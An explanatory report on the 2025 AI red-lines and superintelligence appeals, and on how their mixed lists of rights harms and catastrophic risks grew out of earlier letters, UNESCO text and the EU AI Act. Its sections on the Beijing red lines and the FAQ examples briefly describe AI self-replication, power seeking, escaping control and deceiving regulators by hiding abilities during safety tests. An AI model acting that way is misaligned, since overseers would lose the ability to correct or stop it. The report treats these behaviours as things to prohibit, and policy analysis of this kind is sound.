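# Surveillance, impersonation and pandemic risks in the 2025 AI red-lines and superintelligence appeals

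## The two appeals and the critics of AI they addressed

In the autumn of 2025, campaigners published two open letters asking for limits on artificial intelligence (AI). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September, asks governments to agree on what AI systems must never do and what nobody may use them to do. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October, calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

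Both letters give reasons that mix rights or social harms with catastrophic risks. The Global Call mentions engineered pandemics and "systematic human rights violations" in the same sentence, and the introduction to the Statement lists concerns ranging from the loss of civil liberties to human extinction. These lists combine concerns that different people had mostly campaigned on separately.

### Demands, organisers and signatures

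Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace laureate who co-founded and runs the news site Rappler, announced the Global Call at the United Nations' 80th-anniversary meeting. Three bodies organised it with 20 partner organisations: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit that works on preventing major AI risks; The Future Society, a non-profit concerned with AI governance; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, which does technical research on keeping powerful systems beneficial. By July 2026 CeSIA and The Future Society were managing the campaign.

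In the last sentence of the letter, the signatories ask states to settle on a shared set of red lines before 2027 and to put them into practice, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers define a red line as a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. A ban on mass surveillance would be a red line on use, because it binds the people and organisations that deploy AI. Red lines on behaviour concern what the AI itself can do, such as copying itself without authorisation. The signatories left open which lines governments should draw.

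More than 200 individuals and 70 organisations had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at launch, according to its press release *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). In July 2026 the campaign's site listed more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations. The numbers are small by design, because the organisers invite people and bodies "of significant standing or achievement" and review each submission before they publish the name.

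The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the Statement, is an American non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme large-scale risks. The 30-word Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the work will proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would not apply to other AI. Hardin (2026) wrote in the launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (now dated March 2026 on FLI's site), that leading figures wanted controllable AI tools for specific problems in health, energy and education.

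The Statement's signatures are harder to count. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) put the number at more than 800 on the day of release. FLI then opened the letter to the public, and the count passed 15,000 the same day. It had reached almost 65,000 by the next issue of FLI's monthly newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. FLI's later figures conflict. In June 2026 its list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures, but in July the Statement's own site showed 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI doesn't explain the gap on either page. Its list also dates the Statement to 22 September 2025, a month too early, which is some reason to prefer the lower number.

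Whichever total is right, it is not comparable to the Global Call's 300, because most of the Statement's signatories are members of the public who passed an email check, a spam filter and a review by FLI's vetting team. The few hundred named figures on each list matter far more than the totals for understanding who joined and why.

### The AI safety camp and the AI ethics camp

The AI safety camp consists of researchers and campaigners who worry chiefly about catastrophic misuse of AI and about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Andrea Miotti, who heads the non-profit ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence would mean swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no one could control. He says a national ban must come with international agreements, because these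 systems would threaten every country wherever they were built. He also rejects proposals from AI company chiefs to "pace" development, because he thinks slower development would lead to the same outcome. Others in the camp ask for much less. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, asked only that the world treat the risk of extinction as a priority. People in this camp generally don't deny that AI does harm now. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of dealing with misinformation and malicious use while "also" confronting the threat to human existence. CeSIA, the Berkeley centre and FLI all belong to this camp, judging by their stated missions.

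The AI ethics camp consists of researchers and campaigners who worry mainly about what companies and governments already do with AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers. It includes AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights organisation. In September 2026 a group of heads of state and government called for worldwide safety standards for advanced AI, and cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported the response of AlgorithmWatch's director, Matthias Spielkamp. He welcomed the wish to avert dangers to society, but said politicians overlook that control is being lost over the companies, not over a technology. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, during which the companies could carry on. The European Union and the American government could act at once, in his view, by enforcing existing European legislation and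 the laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable. He argued that the firms would soon stop behaving irresponsibly if they faced fines in the billions or their executives faced prison.

Miotti and Spielkamp both want limits on what AI companies can do, and both think governments are too slow. They disagree about where the danger comes from. If a superintelligent system could permanently escape control, liability after the event is useless, because there may be no court left to impose it. If the danger is a handful of firms that nobody holds to the law, a campaign for a treaty about future systems gives those firms several more years to operate unchecked. A person can believe both, so the dispute is over which concern deserves scarce political attention.

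Two letters in 2023 had made that dispute worse. In March, FLI asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and mentions no present harm. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and some newspapers suspected public relations or an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour. Adding a name beneath those of the chief executives was unlikely to appeal to people whose main complaint was about their companies, though this is an inference from what each camp wants. Spielkamp's remarks are not evidence of what ethics campaigners thought in 2023, because he was speaking three years later about another text. The suspicion lasted, and Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join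 call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, a report on the launch of the superintelligence Statement, raised the question of whether worries about superintelligence also feed AI hype.

A joint appeal was hard but possible. In October 2023, FLI and the advocacy group Encode Justice published a letter on "both present harms and emerging threats". They asked for three concrete policies in the United States, a narrower request than a worldwide prohibition.

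### What a signature covers

An open letter usually has a preamble, which gives the reasons, and an operative demand, the sentence that sets out what should be done. Organisers often add a page of frequently asked questions (FAQ) and send journalists a press release. News reports draw on all four, so it is easy to credit a signatory with views that appear only in the organisers' material.

Everyone who signs endorses the demand, but whether they also endorse the reasons given for it depends on how the organisers laid out the text. The Global Call is four paragraphs of continuous prose under one title, with the reasons first and the demand at the end. A signatory therefore endorses all of it, including the sentence that mentions both pandemics and human rights violations. FLI printed the Statement's reasons under the label "Context" and its demand under the label "Statement", and in the launch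 release Hardin gave only the 30-word demand as "the full statement". A person could therefore sign the Statement without accepting that superintelligence threatens civil liberties or even human survival.

FLI followed the format of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which also put a short explanation above a single sentence. The two introductions share an almost identical phrase about creating "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who agree with the organisers. The format lets people sign the sentence even if they disagree about the reasons for it.

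The Statement's preamble may have influenced signatories, since people read it before they sign. A line about civil liberties may persuade someone to sign even though it isn't part of what they endorse. Someone may also endorse a list whose wording had nothing to do with their decision to sign. Evidence of what people endorsed therefore doesn't establish why they signed, which needs separate evidence.

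The FAQ binds signatories least. The Global Call's organisers mention mass surveillance, human impersonation (AI that lets users believe they are dealing with a person) and self-replication only in the FAQ, as examples of possible red lines. They add that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that the answers may not capture every signatory's views. By July 2026 the organisers had also added events of that year to the FAQ, so the people who signed in September 2025 cannot have read it in that form. Citing Ressa's signature as support for a treaty against mass surveillance, for example, would attribute to her a page she did not sign.

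The wording in press releases is looser still. Hardin defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, whereas the preamble uses "essentially all". The difference is large, since a system could meet the weaker definition while people remained better at many tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used the phrase "vastly more capable than humans".

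Supporters of the 30-word statement interpreted it differently. In the same release Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said of superintelligence that "experts want to ban it", while the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell took it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. A year later Miotti cited the same signatures as evidence of momentum behind an international ban. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026), an article on a later campaign, notes that people who agree that AI needs controls may still want a different scope, timetable or mechanism.

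### Who counts as a rights advocate

In this report, a rights advocate is a person or organisation whose main public work is human rights, civil liberties, press freedom, children's rights or digital rights. A quotation about rights in a press release is not enough to qualify someone. The category partly overlaps with the AI ethics camp. A professor who studies discrimination by algorithms belongs to that camp but may never have campaigned for anyone's rights, while the head of a press freedom organisation is a rights advocate even if they have no stake in the dispute between the camps.

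Thibaut Bruttin is a clear case. He signed the Global Call as director general of Reporters Without Borders, which exists to defend press freedom.

Mary Robinson is a borderline case as a rights advocate, and an important one because she signed both appeals. She was UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and her comment for the Future of Life Institute called for "human-centred AI that serves dignity and justice". But she is also a former President of Ireland, and both sets of organisers presented her that way at launch. The Global Call for AI Red Lines release lists her among former heads of state and ministers, and Hardin introduced her as the "former Irish President". She is also a member of The Elders, which joined the institute in a February 2024 open letter on existential threats, including ungoverned AI, so she may already have been persuaded about catastrophic risk by 2025. Any count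 of the rights advocates on either list should be given both with and without her.

The organisers of the two appeals made different claims about the breadth of their support. The Global Call's organisers wrote that it reached beyond AI scientists to leaders in "economics, human rights, and diplomacy". FLI stressed the political range of its signatories, who included Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the Statement's signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. That may well be true, but a politically broad list can still include hardly anyone who works on surveillance or press freedom.

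Bruttin's signature shows that at least one rights advocate backed an appeal that named rights harms beside catastrophic ones, but not why he did. He may have signed because the text mentions human rights violations, because a fellow defender of the press was launching it at the United Nations, or because he fears engineered pandemics. To credit the list of harms with attracting rights advocates, one would want a signatory who gives it as the reason, or a group of advocates who refused earlier letters without such a list and then signed one that had it.

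## Separate lists of AI dangers, 2018 to 2024

Nearly all the harms in the two 2025 appeals come from older documents. Privacy and human rights groups had campaigned against surveillance and social scoring, while AI safety researchers had warned about weapons and about systems that copy themselves. The two camps' documents overlapped more than their quarrel suggests. In 2018, privacy campaigners wrote a rule about losing control of AI, and the 2023 letter that asked for a pause listed propaganda and job losses first.

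### Surveillance and social scoring

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, runs a coalition called the Public Voice. In October 2018, the coalition published twelve principles for AI, the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), during an international conference of data protection commissioners in Brussels. EPIC called them the first human rights framework for AI in *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018) and counted more than 150 experts and 40 organisations as early supporters.

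Most of the principles protect individuals from automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit or criminal sentences. People have a right, for instance, to know the basis of a decision about them and to have a person make the final determination. Two of the twelve are prohibitions. No institution may run a secret profiling system, and no national government may keep a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents. In an accompanying memorandum, the Public Voice explained that the ban on scoring covers only governments because competition and regulation might restrain a private company's score, but nothing would counterbalance a state's.

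The last principle requires an institution that has set up an AI system to "terminate the system if human control of the system is no longer possible". A September draft on EPIC's site imposed the duty on an institution that "will lose control of the system". The draft was arguably stronger, since it required the institution to act before control was gone. This matters because, in the scenario that most worries AI safety researchers, nobody can switch the system off by the time they realise they need to.

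The coalition's memorandum, though, presented the duty as "the ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system", not as a safeguard against catastrophe. Accountability also runs through the other eleven principles. The drafters did know what AI safety researchers were writing. Their references include the Asilomar AI Principles, which FLI published in 2017, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about harmful scoring algorithms. The Asilomar principles already covered both safety and civil liberties. Their supporters wanted strict controls on AI designed to replicate itself, and they wanted AI not to curtail people's liberty unreasonably.

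European rights groups were using the phrase "red lines" for AI by January 2021. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, and 61 other groups wrote to the European Commission while it was drafting its AI law. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Privacy International and AlgorithmWatch were among those that signed the letter, *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021). The groups were firmest about biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition cameras that scan everyone in a square or a station. They wanted an explicit ban on any indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of biometrics in public that could lead to mass surveillance, and argued that such systems have a "chilling effect" on people's rights and freedoms.

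Their demands for other uses varied. They wanted a ban or a moratorium on automated technologies in border control until independent assessors had checked them, and a legal prohibition on predictive policing. They asked only for legal restrictions on the use of such technologies in welfare systems. They cited systems that governments had already tried, including lie detection for people seeking entry to Europe, the SyRI system in the Netherlands and the profiling of unemployed people in Poland. The letter did not mention weapons, pandemics or systems that escape control.

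eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire* (2021) reports that 116 members of the European Parliament backed the campaign's calls in March. But after a draft of the law leaked in April, EDRi complained in its *Open letter AI and fundamental rights* (2021) that the exceptions were so broad that they undermined "the very principle of a prohibition".

In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, agreed that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The sentence appears in a paragraph on proportionality in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who spoke for the text, explained in the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* that these technologies are invasive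 and infringe on human rights. She did not name any country that uses them.

The Recommendation isn't binding. UNESCO's General Conference recommended that states apply it "on a voluntary basis", and the paragraph doesn't define mass surveillance. *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (IPS, 2021) notes that the 193 member states include countries known to use AI for mass surveillance. The Global Call's organisers later cited the adoption by all 193 as a precedent, but it is a weak one. A government that watches its whole population could accept the sentence without changing what it does, so its acceptance is little indication of whether it would sign an enforceable treaty.

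The rights group AlgorithmWatch, in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), welcomed UNESCO's language on mass surveillance and said it was "sorely missing" from the European Commission's draft law.

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The prohibitions in Article 5 only partly match the 2021 demands. The Act prohibits social scoring by governments or companies when it leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or occurs in an unrelated context. It also prohibits companies from indiscriminately scraping facial images to build recognition databases. It prohibits predicting that a particular person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but it allows software that forecasts where crime will happen. Border authorities may still use AI lie detectors where other law permits them, subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

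The rights groups lost most on facial recognition. The Act prohibits police from identifying people in real time in public places, with three exceptions. Police may do so to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must normally authorise each use in advance. The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded footage, and the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

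The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. They are by far the strongest precedent on surveillance, but they are much narrower than UNESCO's sentence, because the AI Act does not prohibit intelligence agencies from doing some things that the Recommendation advises against.

### Machines that pass as people

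Concern about AI impersonating humans has a separate history, mostly in consumer and election law. A California law passed in 2018 and in effect since July 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Operators can avoid liability by disclosing that the bot is a bot. The law does not cover a chatbot that poses as a lonely stranger without trying to sell anything or influence a vote.

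UNESCO's members went further in principle, agreeing in the Recommendation that states should ensure people can easily tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI that imitates one, and can refuse the interaction and ask for a human. In 2018, the Public Voice had instead asked for an "identification obligation", which requires that the public be told which institution is responsible for a system. A person can know that a bank runs the chat window on its website and still not know whether a human is typing.

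The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a much more alarming case in May 2023, in an essay for *The Atlantic* about "counterfeit people". He compared them to counterfeit money. An economy works only if people can trust the currency, and he thought democracy likewise depends on people trusting that they are talking to one another. He wanted severe penalties for making counterfeit people and for passing them along, as with forged banknotes, and proposed watermarks to identify AI output. The essay doesn't clearly belong to either camp, because it presented bot disclosure, previously a fairly modest rule against fraud, as a defence of civilisation. Dennett also signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement that month.

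In the AI Act, legislators chose disclosure over a ban. Article 50 requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Again, systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime are exempt. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The example of human impersonation in the Global Call's FAQ also concerns only AI that fails to disclose what it is, so the campaigners were asking the world to adopt a rule close to one that Europe had already legislated.

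### Loss of control, weapons and self-replication

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, came a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories argued for a six-month pause by asking whether to let machines spread propaganda and falsehoods everywhere, whether to automate all jobs including the fulfilling ones, whether to build nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

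That list mixed different kinds of harm, two and a half years before the Global Call. Propaganda and job losses are social harms that anyone could worry about without believing that AI might take over. The remedies were mixed too. Besides the pause, the signatories wanted watermarks to separate real from synthetic content, liability for harm caused by AI, and institutions that could cope with disruption to democracy. To support their claim about risks, they cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which are standard works in the AI ethics and AI safety camps respectively.

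Gebru and others called the letter sensationalist and said that it amplified a futuristic scenario at the expense of problems AI was already causing. Her reaction suggests that mentioning a few present harms isn't enough to satisfy critics who think a text's priorities are wrong. But it is poor evidence against mixed lists in general, because the letter left out most of what the ethics camp campaigned on. It contained nothing about surveillance or discrimination, and the word "rights" doesn't appear in its argument. Marc Rotenberg, a prominent privacy campaigner who had spoken for the Universal Guidelines at their launch in Brussels, did sign the letter.

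The letter doesn't mention engineered pandemics either. Its only related reference is a footnote that lists gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities) among technologies that society has paused before.

The extinction statement of May 2023 mentions pandemics only as a comparison. Dan Hendrycks drew the same analogy in the Center for AI Safety's press release, saying that the public wasn't thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. A signatory could accept the comparison without believing that AI would help anyone make a virus.

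The link between AI and biological weapons became a red line in March 2024. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, held its second meeting in Beijing. According to *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter, 24 experts signed the joint statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines:

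- Autonomous replication or improvement. Unless people expressly approve and help, an AI system must not be able to make copies of itself or upgrade itself. Creating new systems of similar or greater ability counts too.
- Power seeking. No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
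- Cyberattacks. No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception. No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it is likely to cross the other lines, or able to.

All five are behaviour red lines, whereas EDRi and its allies had asked for limits on how police forces and welfare offices use AI. The deception line also differs from a ban on human impersonation. A chatbot that convinces a customer it is human doesn't cross it, but a system that says it is AI could still cross it by hiding its abilities during a safety test.

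The weapons line is the nearest thing in these documents to the "engineered pandemics" of the Global Call, though it also covers nuclear and chemical weapons. Its wording is loose, since only states can violate a treaty. The scientists presumably meant that AI shouldn't help anyone do what the conventions forbid. The word "substantially" is harder to interpret, because a regulator has to know how much a person could have achieved with a textbook and a search engine, and then measure what the AI adds, which researchers call uplift. The scientists knew that the lines needed this kind of work, and they asked for better testing methods. They also put the burden on developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines, and wanted developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

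The scope of the list is a simpler explanation for the absence of surveillance than the meeting's location. The scientists had limited themselves to "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", which leaves out most of what rights groups work on. They called the list non-exhaustive and planned to add to it. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes them presenting their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day. A line against mass surveillance would have been awkward there, but China had accepted UNESCO's sentence on the subject in 2021.

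IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a later text in the series, called for developers to show their national authorities that new systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. According to Futurism, Mary Robinson, the former UN human rights chief, signed an IDAIS statement on loss of control and malicious use, so she had supported this programme before either of the 2025 appeals.

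Two months after the Beijing meeting, sixteen companies, including OpenAI and China's Zhipu, agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. The strongest promise, which the UK government highlighted in its press release, was that a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds.

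On paper, the commitments go further than UNESCO's text, because a company that keeps them has to stop. But they are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds, with outside advice "as appropriate". This makes them weak red lines, since the companies bound by them can move them. The commitments also don't specify which harms they cover, except that the harms must be severe.

Governments were a little more specific. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for risks such as AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons. Nobody there promised a threshold for mass surveillance. Such a threshold would have been hard to write because the frameworks measure what a model can do, and a model that recognises faces well enough to unlock a phone can also recognise them in a crowd.

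### Where the lists already overlapped

The table lists the main harms and the documents that dealt with them. "None" means that no document in that column names the harm as a danger from AI. Entries for the AI Act distinguish its binding articles from its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede them.

| Harm | Rights groups and UNESCO, 2018–2021 | AI safety letters and statements, 2023–2024 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
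|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | EDRi: ban on biometric mass surveillance; UNESCO: advice against | None | Partial ban on live identification by police |
| Social scoring | The Public Voice: ban for governments; EDRi: legal limits; UNESCO: advice against | None | Ban |
| Human impersonation | UNESCO: people should be able to recognise an AI | Future of Life Institute: watermarks for synthetic content | Duty to disclose |
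| Disinformation | UNESCO: media literacy | Future of Life Institute: "propaganda and untruth" | Recital |
| Mass unemployment | UNESCO: retraining and social protection | Future of Life Institute: automation of all jobs | None |
| Biological and chemical weapons | None | IDAIS: red line | Recital |
| Self-replication | None | IDAIS: red line | Recital |
| Loss of control | The Public Voice: duty to terminate | Future of Life Institute and IDAIS: named as a risk | Recital |
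| Extinction | None | Center for AI Safety: global priority | None |

Among these texts, surveillance and social scoring appeared only in those about rights, and weapons and self-replication only in those about safety. Disinformation and unemployment had appeared in both kinds since 2023, so anyone drafting a mixed list in 2025 could have taken those two from the pause letter without consulting a rights group. The Global Call's inclusion of "systematic human rights violations", however, departs from what AI safety campaigners had been signing, because nothing like it appears in the pause letter, the extinction statement or the Beijing red lines.

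The two sides were far apart on disease. UNESCO's members, for example, discussed outbreaks in the Recommendation as something that AI could help to mitigate.

Some of the Global Call's other examples also had precedents. Manipulation was on EDRi's list in 2021, and UNESCO's members asked for special attention to AI that abuses people's cognitive biases and to companion robots for children. The AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, including those that exploit a person's age. The nuclear example is more recent. According to the FAQ of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans must remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

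The camps had worked towards the same ban on autonomous weapons for a decade. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and in 2015 FLI published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. A robot that selects and kills people is obviously both a human rights problem and an example of humans giving up control, so neither camp had to accept the other's priorities. Surveillance and self-replication have much less in common, and an organisation that opposes facial recognition has no particular reason to care whether a model can copy itself to another server.

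The AI Act is the only document in the table that deals with both. Its recital on the most capable general-purpose models mentions chemical and biological risks, models that replicate themselves, discrimination, and threats to privacy and human rights. European legislators thus put a mixed list of harms into law more than a year before the 2025 appeals. But the Act treats the harms differently, banning social scoring while requiring a company whose model might help someone make a pathogen to assess and mitigate the risk.

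## How the Global Call for AI Red Lines was drafted in 2025

Some staff at CeSIA, which initiated the Global Call, thought they could finish it within ten days of the international AI summit that France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, but they needed more than seven months. CeSIA's executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, later wrote that he had been more realistic than his colleagues but still wrong by an order of magnitude. His comments on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, explain much of why the text reads as it does, though they are one organiser's account and he made most of them in reply to critics.

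### From the Paris summit to the United Nations

Red lines already had some public backing. In a consultation for the Paris summit and a civil society poll, thousands of citizens and experts prioritized "clear and enforceable red lines for advanced AI", according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), a post on OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The post promotes the Global Call and doesn't represent the OECD's official views. A privacy campaigner and someone worried about runaway AI could both have supported that phrase, so the result is weak evidence of demand for any particular ban.

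A month after the summit, the World Economic Forum (2025) published an article that divided red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours, and the Global Call's organisers used the same division in their FAQ. This let them include both the kind of ban that European rights groups had demanded in 2021 and the kind that scientists had proposed in Beijing in 2024, without ranking them.

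Segerie favoured red lines because he thought states would accept them. He argued that even rival countries have an interest in preventing the worst outcomes, as they had shown with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. Research institutes and advocacy groups widely supported the idea, and most AI companies had agreed to it in principle at the Seoul summit. He conceded that the lines so far were "largely vague" and not ready to implement.

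The organisers' last big hesitation in drafting was whether to ask for an "IAEA for AI", an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread of his short posts, Segerie explained that they dropped the idea mainly because the phrase sounded "technocratic and wonky", whereas non-specialists understand red lines immediately. They instead included the inspectorate in the FAQ as one possible way to check compliance.

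When Maria Ressa announced the appeal at the UN on 22 September, she linked it to a wider need to end the impunity of big technology companies, the Greek news site Infocom reported the next day. Nothing in the appeal's text comes as close to what rights campaigners usually say about AI. Segerie made a more modest case for the appeal, saying that if nations can't yet agree on what they want to do with AI, they should at least agree on what it must never do.

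### The harms in the signed text

In the first of four short paragraphs, the signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warn that AI may soon far exceed human abilities and worsen several dangers. They list, in order, engineered pandemics, disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people (including children), threats to national and international security, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations". The organisers have not changed the list since the launch, when AFP quoted it in full in *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*.

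Some of these phrases are very broad. "Security concerns" could mean anything from cyberattacks to a war between nuclear powers. A commenter on LessWrong joked that a superintelligence destroying the planet would count as a systematic human rights violation. A privacy campaigner might take the same phrase to mean facial recognition. This breadth makes the sentence easy to sign, but it is hard to tell from a signature which violations the person had in mind.

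The Global Call also attributes all these dangers to AI that surpasses people, whereas the European rights groups had objected in 2021 to much cruder systems that were already in use. The word "escalate" implies that the dangers exist today, but the only present misconduct the Global Call describes is by AI systems themselves, some of which have "exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior". It also warns that people will find it harder to keep meaningful control as these systems gain autonomy.

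The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks in its third paragraph for red lines that build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so that all providers of advanced AI are held to the same thresholds. This approach suits a danger such as help with biological weapons, which a company can test its model for, but it suits surveillance poorly. A police force that scans crowds with ordinary facial recognition software isn't a provider of advanced AI, and no threshold for the most capable models would stop it.

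The organisers' press release for the Global Call for AI Red Lines had a slightly different list, which left out unemployment and the manipulation of children. It put loss of human control in the same sentence as pandemics and human rights abuses. It also mentioned recent "tragic cases of AI-driven delusion and suicide", but only as "early glimpses of far greater dangers". Timnit Gebru had objected to a similar emphasis in the 2023 pause letter.

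### The examples in the FAQ

Mass surveillance, human impersonation and self-replication appear only in the FAQ, which is on the same web page as the signed text. Arthur Grimonpont drafted the FAQ's first version, and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, Su Cizem and Tereza Zoumpalova revised it heavily. The FAQ opens with the disclaimer about signatories' views. The organisers left the definition of the lines to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

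At launch the FAQ had eight examples. The table gives them with the precedent that the organisers cite beside each one.

| What the example would prohibit | Kind of red line | Precedent cited |
|---|---|---|
| Giving AI authority over nuclear launches or critical command decisions | Use | Agreement between the United States and China |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and accountability | Use | None |
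| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | UNESCO's Recommendation |
| AI that passes as human without disclosing what it is | Use | None |
| Uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | None |
| AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions |
| AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without authorisation | Behaviour | The 2024 Beijing statement |
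| AI that people can't terminate at once if they lose control of it | Behaviour | The Universal Guidelines for AI |

For self-replication, the organisers cite a consensus of "high-level Chinese and US Scientists". This is slightly inaccurate, because Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three participants whom *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* singles out, work in Canada. The organisers also loosened the Beijing rule by dropping the requirement of human help and covering only significant improvements.

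The termination example is stricter than the duty in the 2018 Universal Guidelines, which begins only once human control is no longer possible. The Global Call's organisers would forbid anyone to develop a system that people couldn't switch off immediately if they lost control of it, so a developer would be in breach before any accident. The organisers list the Guidelines under "scientific consensus", but a coalition of privacy and rights campaigners wrote them. The termination example is the only one that uses a rights group's text to support a ban aimed at loss of control.

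The division into uses and behaviours is not strict, despite the headings. The World Economic Forum uses "behaviour" to mean something the AI system does, but the cyber example prohibits the "uncontrolled release" of attack software, which is something a developer or a criminal does.

The eight examples also match the signed text unevenly. The ban on help with weapons of mass destruction corresponds to the text's mention of engineered pandemics, and the nuclear, autonomous weapons and cyber examples all concern security. Social scoring and mass surveillance most directly match human rights violations. Self-replication and termination correspond to the paragraph on control. At launch, no example dealt with disinformation or unemployment, and only human impersonation was close to the text's mention of manipulation.

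### Two meanings of impersonation

The FAQ's rule on impersonation allows a chatbot to have a human name and voice as long as users know that it is AI. The OECD.AI post uses the word for two bans. The first forbids people to direct an AI system to mimic someone in realistic voice, video or text, because this enables fraud, manipulation and damage to reputations. The second forbids the system itself to claim to be a real person or to be physically present, even if a user instructs it to.

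If a political campaign called voters with a chatbot that used a candidate's cloned voice and began every call by announcing that it was AI, the campaign would comply with the FAQ's rule but violate the post's ban on mimicry. A bank whose chat assistant has an invented name and lets customers assume that a person is typing would break only the FAQ's rule, because the assistant doesn't mimic anyone in particular.

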